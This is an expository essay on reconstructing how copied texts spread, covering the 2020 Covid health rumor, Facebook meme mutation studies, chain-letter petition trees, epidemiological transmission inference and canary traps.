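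In *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011), Shah and Zaman calculated how often the rumor center is the true source once a rumor has spread very widely. They considered a network with no loops, where everyone has the same number of acquaintances.

| Acquaintances per person | Probability of finding the source |
|---|---|
| 2 (a line) | 0% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 27% |
| Very many | approaches 30.7% |

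On a line, the rumor travels a random distance each way, so the source is almost never exactly in the middle. In the larger networks, the source is the center only if none of its branches has grown to more than half of the total. A branch that gets an early lead has more people to spread the rumor and tends to keep its lead, so waiting for the rumor to reach more people doesn't help. But the center tends to be someone who heard the rumor early. When each person has three acquaintances, Shah and Zaman's formula gives an 81% chance that the center is one of the first four people to have the rumor.

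Real networks have loops, and some people have far more acquaintances than others. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, a person with four acquaintances gets four times the score of a person with two, but is only twice as likely to be the source. They correct for this by also estimating how probable the different orders are. The method always returns a center, even if many people heard the rumor from the same broadcast and no one passed it on.

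### A health rumor in 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a list of dubious medical tips spread by copying and pasting. Journalists trying to trace it had dated posts and changing text, which Shah and Zaman's investigator lacks, but they had no map of who had read what. The earliest version the BBC found for *Coronavirus: How bad information goes viral* was from 7 February 2020, in a Facebook group with nearly 2,000 members. It began "My classmate's uncle and nephew, graduated with a master's degree", and claimed that anyone with a runny nose didn't have the virus. The woman who posted it didn't reply to the BBC.

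Several days later a man in India named Glen posted a longer version in several groups. It kept the sentence about a phone call from the medical relative, but Glen told the BBC that he had received no call and had only forwarded the text. On 27 February an 84-year-old Englishman named Peter posted a version with further additions. Snopes' *‘Uncle With Masters Degree’ Gets Facts Wrong in Coronavirus ‘Announcement’* (2020) reported that people had shared his post more than 370,000 times by 5 March, and concluded that he didn't appear to be the author.

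The claimed source changed as the text spread. A 22 February version, described in BOOM's *Viral posts falsely claim runny nose is not a coronavirus symptom*, credited a named doctor, while later versions credited a member of the Stanford hospital board.

The text probably began in Chinese. The Taiwan FactCheck Center examined a Chinese message that matches the start of the 7 February post almost sentence by sentence, except that it mentions only a nephew. The English post has "uncle and nephew" but then refers to them as "he", which looks like a mistranslation of the Chinese phrase for a nephew by blood. If so, the uncle in the rumor's nickname came from a translation error. Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, has a differently worded English version that begins with "A nephew of my friend", which suggests that someone else translated the message separately.

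The dates don't prove this direction, because the Taiwanese report is undated and cites a press release from 6 February, only a day before the English post. The awkward translation is better evidence, because a Chinese translator working from the English would have had to turn two relatives into one and make the sentence sensible.

The nephew's message was also only one part of the list. The claim that the virus dies at 26–27 degrees had circulated separately in Chinese, and its senders credited a hospital director. The hospital told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that none of its directors had said it. In an undated English copy on IRCCloud, a chat service, this claim follows the nephew's message after the stray words "Dean Reference Repost", which may be left over from the claim's original heading. A numbered list of doctor's advice comes next. *Holding breath for 10 seconds detects coronavirus?*,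 on the fact-checking site That's Nonsense, treats the tips from Shenzhen as one section of a longer message. The parts of the text therefore have different roots.

### Three meanings of "origin"

"Where did this come from?" could mean three things. One is the root of the sample, which for the English copies of the nephew's message could be the 7 February post, an earlier English text that nobody kept, or a Chinese message if there were two translations. Collecting more copies can move the root further back.

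Nobody has identified the person who composed the message. Even a perfect reconstruction of the root might not help, because the root might itself be a copy.

The spreading event is whatever turned an obscure text into a common one. Here it was Peter's post, which came after the list had circulated in relatively small groups for nearly three weeks. Rumor centrality would probably have picked Peter too, because so many people got the text through him. Similarly, an AI agent that founds a message board may enable the spread of an instruction it didn't write.

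A text can spread widely more than once. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) reported that the nephew's message began circulating in Chinese again in January 2022, joined to several other rumors from 2020. Finding Peter's post would not explain why the message spread again.

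## Working out who copied whom

Suppose another letter, E, turns up that matches A word for word. Tom has A and Ida has E. The two letters belong at the same point on the family tree, but Tom may have given the text to Ida, Ida may have given it to Tom, or a third person, Max, may have given it to both or passed it from one to the other. The wording fits all of these histories equally well.

Suppose the investigator also finds a date showing that Ida had the text before Tom, or a record showing that the two never had contact.

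| History | Ida had it first | Tom and Ida had no contact |
|---|---|---|
| Tom gave it to Ida | ruled out | ruled out |
| Ida gave it to Tom | possible | ruled out |
| Max gave it to both | possible | possible |
| Tom gave it to Max, who gave it to Ida | ruled out | possible |
| Ida gave it to Max, who gave it to Tom | possible | possible |

Each fact rules out two histories, and together they rule out three. But the date has to show when each person first had the text. If it shows only when Tom wrote out the surviving letter, he may have sent Ida an earlier copy that nobody kept.

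An unknown copyist is the hardest possibility to rule out, because that person may be either the common source of two known copies or a link between them. Volz and Frost (2013), in *Inferring the Source of Transmission with Phylogenetic Data*, describe the same difficulty with infections, where the unknown person is a patient nobody tested. *Ethics of Identifying Individuals Involved in HIV Transmission Events by Phylogenetics* warns that people often confuse the direction of transmission with direct transmission. Genetic evidence can show that one person's virus is ancestral to another's without showing that nobody came between them.

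Implausible links can help to estimate how many other links are wrong. *Inferring HIV-1 transmission networks and sources of epidemic spread in Africa* describes 537 pairs of people whose viruses were very closely related. In 80 of the pairs, both people were women. HIV very rarely passes sexually between women, so most of these pairs were probably connected through someone missing from the data. From this the researchers calculated that up to 35% of the closely related male–female pairs might not be direct transmissions either. Someone tracing a text could similarly count how many of the inferred links join people who couldn't have been in touch.

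### How often a copy changes

How much we can infer from the wording about who copied whom depends mainly on the *mutation rate*, the probability that a copy differs from the text it was made from. At a rate of 0.11, 89% of copies match their source exactly. If each copying step is independent, the text is still unchanged after ten steps with probability 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31.

| Mutation rate | Copies identical to their parent | Ten-hop chains with no change | Average number of hops with a change, out of ten |
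|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.11 | 89% | 31% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | almost none | 9 |

When copying rarely changes the text, there are too few changes to put the copies in order. Suppose a chain of ten successive copies leaves eleven letters, including the original, and the only change happens between the fifth and the sixth. The investigator then has five letters with one wording and six with another. Even if the investigator knows that the letters form a single chain and which wording is older, 5! × 6! = 86,400 orders are still possible.

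A change rate close to 1 would be ideal if every copyist made one small, distinctive change and kept all the earlier ones, because each step of copying could then be identified. But people who change a text every time usually change a lot of it, as language models may do when they reword a message. If each copyist replaced 30% of the words at random, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the original words would be left after ten copies. Later copyists would also replace the changes made by earlier ones, removing the evidence of which copies were related. The investigator therefore needs to know how much of the text a typical change alters, as well as how often changes happen.

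### The Facebook study

Adamic and colleagues measured mutation rates in 4,087 memes, using more than 460 million Facebook posts from April 2009 to October 2011. Facebook had just raised its 160-character limit on status updates, so a post could fit both a story and an instruction to copy it. Because such posts had no share button yet, people had to copy and paste or retype a post to pass it on, and could edit it first.

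From earlier posts of the same meme by the user or the user's friends, the researchers' software chose the one with the closest text as a post's parent. If several were equally close, it chose the most recent. A post that exactly matched a friend's earlier post counted as a copy, and one that matched none of them counted as a mutation. Some posts had no possible parent, perhaps because someone had deleted it or because the text had come from a Facebook page instead of a friend, so the result was many separate trees.

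This rule tends to underestimate mutation. Suppose Ida is friends with both Tom and Lena. She copies Tom's post and cuts its last sentence, which happens to produce the version Lena has already posted. The software then records an exact copy of Lena's post. When several friends have posted identical words, the software's choice of source is also a guess. This was probably common in memes that people mostly copied exactly.

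The meme that the researchers describe most fully began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". It added that nobody should go broke from getting sick, and asked readers who agreed to post it as their status for the rest of the day. More than 470,000 people posted this exact version, and another 60,000 put "thinks that" in front so that it followed the user's name. The third most popular version added a sentence in the middle about being only as strong as the weakest. Business Insider's *Facebook Discovered How Stuff Goes Viral By Analyzing Thousands Of Your Posts* reports 121,605 variants in 1.14 million posts. The meme's mutation rate of 0.11 implies about 125,000 mutated copies, so most changes seem to have produced a wording that nobody had posted before.

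The researchers drew a tree that linked each variant to its most likely ancestor. Some people had changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and whole branches of the tree kept that change. Much of this was surely inheritance, but the software chose parents by textual similarity, so it would tend to group posts with the same phrase whether or not one was copied from another.

The same caution applies to the finding that, in a sample of memes with chains of at least ten hops, the edit distance from the first post generally increased with the number of hops. Repeated imperfect copying should produce this pattern, and the distance grew even though the rule for choosing parents favored small changes.

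A meme's mutation rate stayed almost constant over time and had no overall effect on how many copies it produced. Only a few memes had rates above 0.5, and most of those were games that told people to change the text, for example by adding their children's birth weights or the number-one song on the day they were born.

### Why a few wordings dominate

The two most popular versions of the health-care meme account for about 530,000 posts. The other 121,603 variants average about five posts each. Adamic and colleagues found that a simple model, the *Yule process*, could produce this kind of inequality. Udny Yule used it in 1925 to explain why some groups of species are much larger than others.

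The process starts with one copy of a text. At any moment, every existing copy is equally likely to be the next one that someone copies. The new copy starts a new variant with probability μ, the mutation rate, and otherwise adds one to its parent's variant. A variant with 1,000 copies therefore grows about a hundred times as fast as one with ten, although neither is better written. After a long time, the share of variants with at least *y* copies is:

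```
P(at least y copies) = 1/(1 + s) × 2/(2 + s) × ... × (y - 1)/(y - 1 + s)

where s = 1/(1 - μ)
```

Each fraction is the share of variants with at least a given number of copies that have at least one more. At a mutation rate of 0.11, *s* is about 1.12, so 1/2.12, or 47%, of variants have at least two copies, and the other 53% occur only once.

| Copies of a variant | Share of variants at μ = 0.11 | Share of variants at μ = 0.5 |
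|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 47% | 33% |
| 10 or more | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 100 or more | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.045% | 0.0002% |

Frequent mutation keeps any one wording from becoming very common, because so many of its copies start new variants instead.

When mutation is rare, the formula predicts that the number of variants with exactly *y* copies falls roughly as 1/*y*². Variants with 1,000 copies should be about a hundred times rarer than variants with 100. Of the 123 largest memes, 121 fitted this type of curve, with an average exponent of 2.01. Many other processes can produce the same type of curve, so the researchers also checked whether each meme's mutation rate predicted how unequal its variants were. For memes in which at least 90% of posts followed a friend's post, the correlation was a nearly perfect −0.97. It weakened to −0.60 for memes that had spread partly outside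 the friendship network, where the software measured the mutation rate less accurately.

Under the Yule process, a wording may be common only because it appeared early, so an investigator has reason to be careful when interpreting popularity. A common wording also may not be the first. Adamic and colleagues say only that the most popular health-care version emerged early on.

### Wordings that spread better

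Some phrases seemed to help a text get copied. Variants containing "see how many people" had 2.85 times as many copies, on average, as variants of the same meme without it, and those containing "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many. Another formula was to say that 95% of readers wouldn't copy the text but that the 5% with some good quality would. Variants with "won't" followed by "will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. Variants that had accidentally picked up the words "comment like unlike" from Facebook's buttons were a quarter as popular as those without them. These are comparisons of existing posts, not experiments, so some of a phrase's apparent effect may be due to the people who used it.

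People also carried successful phrases from one meme to another. Of the 144 memes with the "won't … will" formula, 102 got it from someone who had used it, or whose friend had used it, in another meme. Adamic calls these phrases "little boosters" in The University Record's *U-M researchers find Facebook memes can evolve like genes*. Such phrases are poor evidence of descent because two memes can share one without having a common ancestor. People sometimes joined whole memes together. Someone combined a meme against bullying with one about a sick child, and more than 10,000 people copied the result exactly.

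Where a change occurs also affects how strongly it indicates who copied whom. Four words in a row from the middle of a meme's most popular version survived in 70% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four. People who select text with a mouse easily miss the beginning or end, so two copies that lack the same ending may have lost it independently.

Other changes brought the health-care meme to new audiences. One version said no one should be without a beer because they can't afford one, and conservatives posted versions attacking the health-care law. Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a health-care version. This suggests people were parodying something they had seen, although the meme was so popular that many of them would have had such a friend anyway.

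### What the platform's records added

The researchers could have counted the variants and built a family tree from the text alone, but they could not have put the 470,000 identical posts in order. Facebook's records supplied the time of each post, the person who made it and that person's friends, which ruled out most of the possible sources for each copy. The collection was also nearly complete, so fewer people like Max were missing from it.

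Friendship shows only that someone had a chance to see a post. A different Facebook meme asked people to comment on how they had met the person who posted it, and then to copy the text to their own status. *How You Met Me* (Adamic, Lento and Fiore, 2012) used these comments as evidence that someone had read a particular post. The study found 2.57 million posts, and the comments connected 2.17 million users in a single network. The longest chain had 82 steps. On days when the meme seemed nearly extinct, it was still passing between a few hundred people, and the comments showed that outbreaks months apart belonged to the same network.

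People who posted the meme had commented on an average of 2.3 earlier posts. The researchers treated the earliest of these as the parent, whereas the larger Facebook study chose the most recent post among equally similar ones. Either rule could pick the wrong parent. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) finds that small decisions like this can change the apparent structure of a post's spread.

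Some platforms' records misrepresent who copied whom. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) explains that Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original post, even when a user found it through someone else's retweet. A chain of ten people then looks like nine people who all got the text from one source. Some email petitions do preserve the order of copying, because each signer adds a name below the earlier ones.

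Without any such records, a shared error can at least show that people didn't copy from the original. In August 2008 Barack Obama said in a speech that John McCain wouldn't "follow" bin Laden to the cave where he lives. Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011), in *Memes Online*, found that 84% of the online quotations they collected were worded wrongly, for example as "go to the cave". Most of the people who misquoted the speech must have relied on another report of it. The error doesn't show whether they copied one another or all used the same live blog.

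Simmons and colleagues also looked for a pattern that would distinguish copying from another copy from copying the original. In a large collection of quotations from blogs and news sites, the typical quotation grew longer until interest peaked, then became shorter as people trimmed quotations that others had already trimmed. Blog posts that quoted directly from New York Times articles showed a weaker decline and no early increase. These patterns describe thousands of quotations taken together and can't identify the source of any one of them.

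### How outbreak investigators combine the evidence

Investigators of infectious diseases also have to get from a family tree to a transmission tree. They compare the genomes of the viruses or bacteria found in different patients, which pick up mutations as copied texts do. In *Genomic Infectious Disease Epidemiology in Partially Sampled and Ongoing Outbreaks*, Didelot, Fraser and colleagues (2017) start with a dated family tree, give each patient a color, and paint each part of the tree with the color of the person who carried the infection at that time. Wherever the color changes along a branch, one person infected another. Their method can also add colors for people nobody tested.

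Many colorings fit the same tree, so programs use other evidence to choose among them. Suppose Ida's letter E must have come from either Tom's letter A, which is identical to it, or Lena's letter B. People usually pass such letters on within a week. Tom's letter is a month older than Ida's and Lena's is three days older, so the dates favor Lena. Contact records list 80% of the meetings at which someone passed on a letter, and also 10% of pairs who passed nothing between them. They list Lena and Ida but not Tom and Ida, which also favors Lena.

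| Source | Probability of the text | Probability of the delay | Probability of the contact records | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.000178 |
| Lena | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.000144 |

The wording alone favors Tom over Lena by 890 to one, because otherwise Ida would have had to make two particular changes to B. With the dates and contacts included, Tom is only slightly more likely than Lena, at 55% to 45%.

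Programs multiply factors like these for every person in a possible transmission tree. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Suster and Altmann's *Inference of epidemic networks* (2025) also includes factors for how many people each patient infected and how likely investigators were to detect each case. Like the tree-building program MrBayes, their program samples many probable trees, but it can also shift a date or add an undetected patient from one tree to the next. When they applied the method to early Covid-19 cases in Australia, genetic data led to trees with fewer undetected patients, while location data led to trees with more.

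Pathogen genomes are often less useful than expected for working out who infected whom. Campbell, Strang and colleagues (2018), in *When are pathogen genome sequences informative of transmission events?*, simulated outbreaks of ten diseases and counted the mutations between the pathogen genomes of each patient and the person who infected them. Under one of their two models, the average was below one for eight of the ten diseases. In outbreaks of two of the bacteria, more than 90% of the genomes were identical. The reconstructed transmission trees improved most in accuracy as the average rose from zero to one mutation per transmission, and further mutations added little. The simulations assumed an error-free genome from every patient, so real outbreaks would be harder to reconstruct.

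In *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity*, Tran-Kiem and Bedford (2024) estimated how often a pathogen's genome is exactly the same in a newly infected person as in the person who infected them. The Facebook meme changed even less often than the influenza virus.

| What passes from one person to another | Identical after one hop |
|---|---|
| SARS | 27% |
| Ebola | 51% |
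| H3N2 influenza | 82% |
| Health-care meme | 89% |

If changes occur at random, 89% corresponds to about 0.12 changes per hop, near the bottom of the range where Campbell and colleagues found that accuracy improves most. An investigator with only the text of such a meme could expect to identify few of the individual links.

Contact data can make up for much of this. Campbell, Cori and colleagues' *Bayesian inference of transmission chains* (2019) tested a program that tried to identify who had infected each patient in simulated Ebola outbreaks. Each patient also met an average of two others without passing on the infection.

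| Evidence | Infectors correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Dates | 9% |
| Dates and genomes | 28% |
| Dates and 60% of the real contacts | 44% |
| Dates, genomes and 80% of the real contacts | 79% |

An incomplete list of contacts was more useful than a complete set of genomes, but the best result needed both.

*Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data* (Jombart, Cori and colleagues, 2014) used dates and genomes to infer who infected whom among the first 13 cases of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. It found a well-supported source for only half of the cases. In one of the clearer chains, the second patient's virus had one mutation that the first patient's lacked, and the third patient's had that mutation and three more.

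When Campbell and his colleagues added six reported contacts, the likely direction of infection between two early patients reversed. The contact records didn't show who infected whom, but they changed the estimated dates of infection. The program found no support for infection through another reported contact, because ten mutations separated the two patients' viruses. When the researchers forced the program to treat every contact as an infection, the resulting tree fitted the dates and genomes much worse.

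### Where texts differ from infections

These programs can't simply take letters in place of genomes. They assume that each patient caught the infection from one other person, but a copyist can combine two letters, as someone did with the bullying and sick-child memes. Many also assume that only one version passes between two people, but someone who forwards a text may have several versions to choose from, or may go back to the original and undo changes that others have made.

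A virus keeps mutating inside a patient, who is usually infectious for a limited period, whereas a letter in a drawer doesn't change, and its owner can copy it ten years later. The number of differences between two texts may therefore be some guide to how many times people copied them, but little guide to how many years passed. The typical delay between receiving a text and passing it on, which is a factor in the calculation, may also be hard to estimate. Two Facebook chain letters merged in October 2011, more than two years after each had first appeared, and some people posted the same meme twice, years apart.

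The genetic models also treat mutations as random. Copyists make many changes deliberately, so different copyists correct the same misspellings, add the same popular phrases and adapt a text to what their friends will like. Treating these changes as random would overstate how closely the copies are related.

A disease that spreads by close contact requires two people to meet, but anyone can copy a public post from a stranger. The lack of a recorded contact between two people is therefore much weaker evidence against copying than against infection, unless the records cover every place where the copier could have read the text.

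## Copies that record their own descent, and copies nobody kept

Some texts include a record of who passed them on. Email petitions that circulated around 2000 asked each recipient to add a name at the bottom and forward the result to friends, so every copy lists its signers in the order they signed.

| Copy | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth, Tom, Lena, Max |
| 2 | Ruth, Tom, Lena, Ida |
| 3 | Ruth, Lena, Tom, Paul |

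According to copies 1 and 2, the petition went from Ruth to Tom to Lena, and from Lena to both Max and Ida. Nobody could have worked out this transmission tree from the wording of the petition. Copy 3 conflicts with it because someone swapped Tom and Lena.

To resolve the conflict, a program can count how many copies list each pair of names consecutively in that order, then look for the tree with the highest total. Ruth–Tom and Tom–Lena each occur in two copies, while Ruth–Lena and Lena–Tom occur in only one, so the program keeps the first two links. It also attaches Paul to Tom, because copy 3 is the only evidence about Paul. If Paul really signed below Lena, the tree places him one step too close to Ruth.

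A list also omits anyone who forwarded the petition without signing it. If Tom's sister passed his copy to Lena, Lena's name still comes right after Tom's.

### The Iraq and public radio petitions

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, reconstructed the spread of two petitions from copies posted to public mailing lists. One, from 2002–2003, opposed the coming war in Iraq. The other began circulating in 1995 and asked the U.S. government to keep funding National Public Radio (NPR) and public television. Both grew out of hoaxes or misunderstandings, but almost everyone who signed seems to have thought they were real.

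The searches found 637 copies of the Iraq petition with different lists of names, and 316 copies of the NPR petition, with 13,052 signers. Copyists had damaged the lists in much the same ways as they damage other texts.

| Change | What Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg found |
|---|---|
| Substitution | the names of political figures in place of signers |
| Omission or insertion | one to five names in the middle of some copies but not others |
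| Repetition | blocks of two to 20 names that occur twice, sometimes hundreds of names apart |
| Rearrangement | one copy in which short blocks of names had changed places |
| Mixing | one copy that intermingled the endings of two others |

Signers' details also varied. One person might appear as both "John Smith Santa Monica Calif" and "John Smith Santa Monica USA". The software treated two such entries as the same person if they came after the same name and differed by only a few characters.

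This left 19,302 people and 19,784 links between them in the Iraq petition. A tree has one fewer link than it has people, so the software removed 483 links, using the same rule as in the example. It then dropped anyone who no longer had a posted copy below them. The final tree had 18,119 signers.

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg found a long, narrow tree. The typical signer was 288 hops from the start, no more than 82 signers were the same number of hops from the start, and 94.26% of signers had exactly one name directly below theirs. They had reason to expect a short, bushy tree, because in the few messages that still had their address lists, senders had usually forwarded the petition to many people at once.

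They first tried to reproduce this shape with a simple simulation on the friendship links of 4.4 million users of LiveJournal, an online community. In each round, 65% of new recipients discarded the petition and the others forwarded it to all their friends. The visible part of the resulting tree was very different from the real one. Its typical depth was five hops, and it had as many as 9,625 signers at a single depth.

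The simulation came much closer when recipients waited for different lengths of time and often replied to everyone on the email. Suppose Ruth sends the petition to Tom, Lena and Max. If all three sign immediately, they produce three short lists, each with Ruth's name and one other. But if Tom signs first and replies to the whole group, Lena can add her name to his copy the next day, and Max can add his to hers a week later, producing one list with four names. In the simulation, recipients always signed the longest list they had received, which made long chains more likely.

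In the best match, about 95% of participants replied to the group and about 22% posted their copies publicly. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the real petition. The tree has 17,562 signers with at least one name below them, so at that rate about 3,900 should have posted a copy, but the searches found copies from only 63. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had matched the simulation to the tree's depth, width and share of signers with one successor, none of which depends directly on that number. They also had too few dates and address lists to check whether people had replied in this way.

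### A letter that happened to survive

A simpler explanation starts with the fact that nobody studies petitions that die out after a few hops. The mathematics comes from Francis Galton's nineteenth-century question of why family names disappear. In a *Galton–Watson process*, each individual has a random number of successors, drawn independently from the same distribution.

Suppose everyone who gets a letter tosses a coin, makes two copies if it lands heads, and throws the letter away if it lands tails. The average is one new copy per letter. The letter dies at the first hop with probability ½. To die within two hops, it must either die at once or produce two copies that both die at the next hop:

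```
probability of dying within 2 hops = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2)^2 = 0.625
```

Repeating the calculation gives the results for later hops, with the previous answer replacing the ½ inside the brackets each time. The average number of copies in circulation is always one, so the few letters that survive must have many copies each.

| Hops | Chance that the letter is still circulating | Average number of copies if it is |
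|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 53 |

About one letter in fifty lasts a hundred hops, although every letter has the same text and every recipient behaves the same way. These letters survive by chance, so someone who collected only them might search in vain for a clever phrase or influential sender that explained their success.

Lines of descent often die out even when the population tends to grow. *A branching process leads to a broadly spread distribution* (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, 2007) gives an example in which 70% of individuals leave two offspring and 30% leave none. Lines average about 30 descendants after ten generations, but 43% die out. Large spreads are also rare online. Messy Matters' *This is Viral* describes tracing more than a billion news stories, pictures and videos on Twitter and finding only hundreds of truly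 viral events.

Golub and Jackson (2010) tested whether this kind of selection could account for the long, thin trees in the *Supporting Information* to their article on the petitions. In their simulation, each signer sent the petition to 30 new people, each of whom had a probability of just under 1/30 of signing it and sending it on. The average signer therefore had slightly less than one successor (2,441/2,442). Large trees almost never appeared if the average was much lower, and they had the wrong shape if it was above one.

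Golub and Jackson then imitated how the real copies had been found. They picked about 70 signers at random from each simulated tree, kept only those signers and the people above them on their lists, and discarded the tree unless what remained had between 2,442 and 3,250 signers. The lower limit was the size of one of the three separate trees that the NPR copies had formed.

The 10,000 trees that passed were close to the NPR trees in depth and width. They also nearly matched the 2,442-signer tree in the shares of signers with no successors, one successor, two and so on. On average, changing the number of successors for 0.6% of the signers would have made the match exact.

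The full simulated trees looked quite different from their visible parts. A few signers had as many as eight successors, but most of those successors had nobody below them who posted a copy, so their branches disappeared. A signer with eight successors usually appeared to have only one.

Golub and Jackson's simulation reproduced the shape of the tree without delays, group replies or a friendship network. Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010) quotes their main article, which applies the same argument to the war petition. Golub and Jackson chose the simulation's settings after a short search for ones that produced a match, so the match doesn't prove that the petitions spread this way. People may well have replied to the group, but the shape of the tree is poor evidence that they did, since a process without group replies can produce the same shape.

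### Estimating how many people signed

In *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell call a petition *self-recording* because it accumulates information about its own route. Each posted copy reveals only one path, so seven of every eight successors can be missing from view. They proved that if the number of successors per signer is limited and only a tiny, random share of signers post their copies, nearly everyone in the visible tree will have exactly one successor. This holds for almost any tree, even if the petition doesn't follow a Galton–Watson process.

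The Iraq petition's visible tree has 557 ends, meaning signers with no visible successor, and all of them posted their copies. A tree has fewer branching points than ends, so at most 556 signers could have had two or more visible successors. That leaves at least 17,006 of the 18,119 signers, or 93.9%, with exactly one visible successor. The observed share, 94.26%, was therefore almost inevitable once 557 ends had revealed so many signers, and we can infer very little from it about how many people each signer persuaded.

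Kleinberg and his colleagues also found a way to estimate the size of the whole tree, including the branches that nobody posted. This is difficult because the investigator doesn't know what share of signers posted their copies. Dividing the number of posters by the number of visible signers would overestimate that share, since the 557 people at the ends of branches are visible only because they posted.

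The other signers are visible because somebody below them posted, whether or not they did so themselves. They can therefore serve as a fair sample:

```
share who posted  = (620 - 557) / (18,119 - 557)
                  = 63 / 17,562
                  = 0.36%

number of signers = 620 / 0.0036
                  = about 173,000
```

If 0.36% of all signers posted a copy, and 620 copies are in the tree, there must have been about 173,000 signers. The visible tree contains about a tenth of them. A set of 147 petition emails with intact address lists averaged 20.37 recipients each, which implies about 3.5 million emails in all.

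This total also fits the Golub and Jackson explanation reasonably well. In a Galton–Watson process with an average of one successor, the typical depth of a large tree grows roughly as the square root of its size. The square root of 173,000 is 416, the same order of magnitude as the observed 288 hops. If the number of signers had doubled at every hop, the petition would have reached 173,000 people in about 17 hops.

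Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being between half and twice the true number. This holds only if all signers are equally likely to post and each decides independently. The researchers reported evidence that this was not true of the Iraq signers.

| Position in the tree | Signers with a visible successor | Posted a copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
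| Within ten hops of an end | 5,351 | 48 | 0.90% |
| Farther away | 12,211 | 15 | 0.12% |

Once one person sends a petition to a mailing list with a public archive, friends on the same list are likely to do so too, often by replying to everyone. The estimate of 173,000 signers is very sensitive to this. The higher rate would imply only 69,000 signers and the lower one 505,000. Neither is a better estimate, but each differs from 173,000 by more than a factor of two.

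The method also gives no useful answer when everyone receives the text directly from one source. Suppose Ruth sends a petition to thousands of people, none of them forwards it, and 100 post their copies. The visible tree consists of Ruth and 100 endpoints. Ruth is the only signer whose choice to post or not could help estimate the posting rate, and one person's choice is too little evidence, so the same 100 copies could come from a mailing to 200 people or to 200,000.

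Lists may be incomplete, because forwarded emails often include only the last few messages and a copyist may delete the top of a long list. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the total can still be estimated if each copy keeps enough of the most recent names for the fragments to overlap. The number of names required is one divided by the posting rate, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the tree. For the Iraq petition, one divided by the posting rate is about 280.

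### What missing copies hide

Most texts have no list of names, so a lost copy can disappear without trace. Suppose only the copies made by Max and Ida survive. If they still have their lists, an investigator can name Ruth as the first signer and see that the petition reached Lena through Tom. Without the lists, the investigator can at most infer from the wording that the two copies share an ancestor, which would be Lena's. Lena would then appear to be the origin, and the history would omit Ruth and Tom.

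| Question | Copies with complete lists | Copies without lists |
|---|---|---|
| How many hops lie between the start and this copy? | The number of names, less one | Unknown, because a lost copy with no changes leaves no sign |
| How many people did someone pass the text to? | At least the number of visible branches | At least the number of visible branches, if the person can be identified |
| Where did it begin? | With the first name | At the root of the surviving copies or earlier |
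| Did Tom have it before Ida? | Yes, if his name is above hers | Only dates or inherited changes can show this |

Missing copies hide branching, but the depth of a surviving copy can still be read from its list of names. If a posted petition has 300 names, it passed through 300 signers, even if every other copy is lost. But a signer with one visible successor may have had twenty. Ranking people by their visible branches doesn't show who did most to spread the petition, because one lucky posting far down the tree can bring a branch into view.

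For an ordinary text, the lost copies also make the history look shorter, since two luck letters that are adjacent on a family tree may have hundreds of lost letters between them. Finding some of those letters would add steps between the two but wouldn't undo a well-supported relationship.

A person's absence from the visible tree is the weakest evidence of all. About nine out of ten signers of the Iraq petition don't appear in it, so a missing name hardly suggests that the person didn't sign.

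A list's accuracy also depends on the honesty of everyone who handled it. The copyist who typed in politicians' names added signers who never saw the petition, and a person who wanted to hide the origin could delete the first fifty names. A counter that goes up by one with each copy, like those in some self-copying prompts for language models, is as easy to alter and doesn't identify anyone. The logs that software keeps of AI agents' messages are harder for a copyist to change.

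### Giving every recipient a different copy

An author who expects a text to leak can give each recipient a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Intelligence agencies have long done this, and call it a *canary trap* or barium meal test. A mapmaker's invented street proves copying, but it can't show which copy of the map a rival used because it is the same in every copy.

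For example, a memo might contain this sentence:

> Please [send/return] the [form/sheet] [by/before] Friday.

A text with three places that can each be worded in two ways has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Ten places give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so an author can send a different version to each of 1,024 people and keep a record of who got which. If a complete copy turns up in a newspaper, the author can look up its combination of wordings to see who received it. If the newspaper quotes only a passage containing three of the ten places, 128 recipients are still possible.

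The mark identifies whose copy leaked, but someone else may have leaked it. If Tom forwards his memo to Ida and she gives it to a reporter, the reporter's copy has Tom's mark, and so does every later copy. A mark can therefore show which of the author's recipients a branch started from, but not what happened within the branch.

Recipients who suspect a trap can compare their copies. If 0 stands for the first wording at each place and 1 for the second, Tom and Lena might have these versions:

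```
Tom      0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1
Lena     0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0
           ^   ^         ^ ^
Leaked   0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
```

Their copies differ in four places. They can make 16 combinations by choosing either wording at each place, and 14 of those match neither copy. If the author has used all 1,024 versions, each of the 14 belongs to an innocent recipient. When the pair leak one of them, the author looks it up and accuses that recipient, say Paul.

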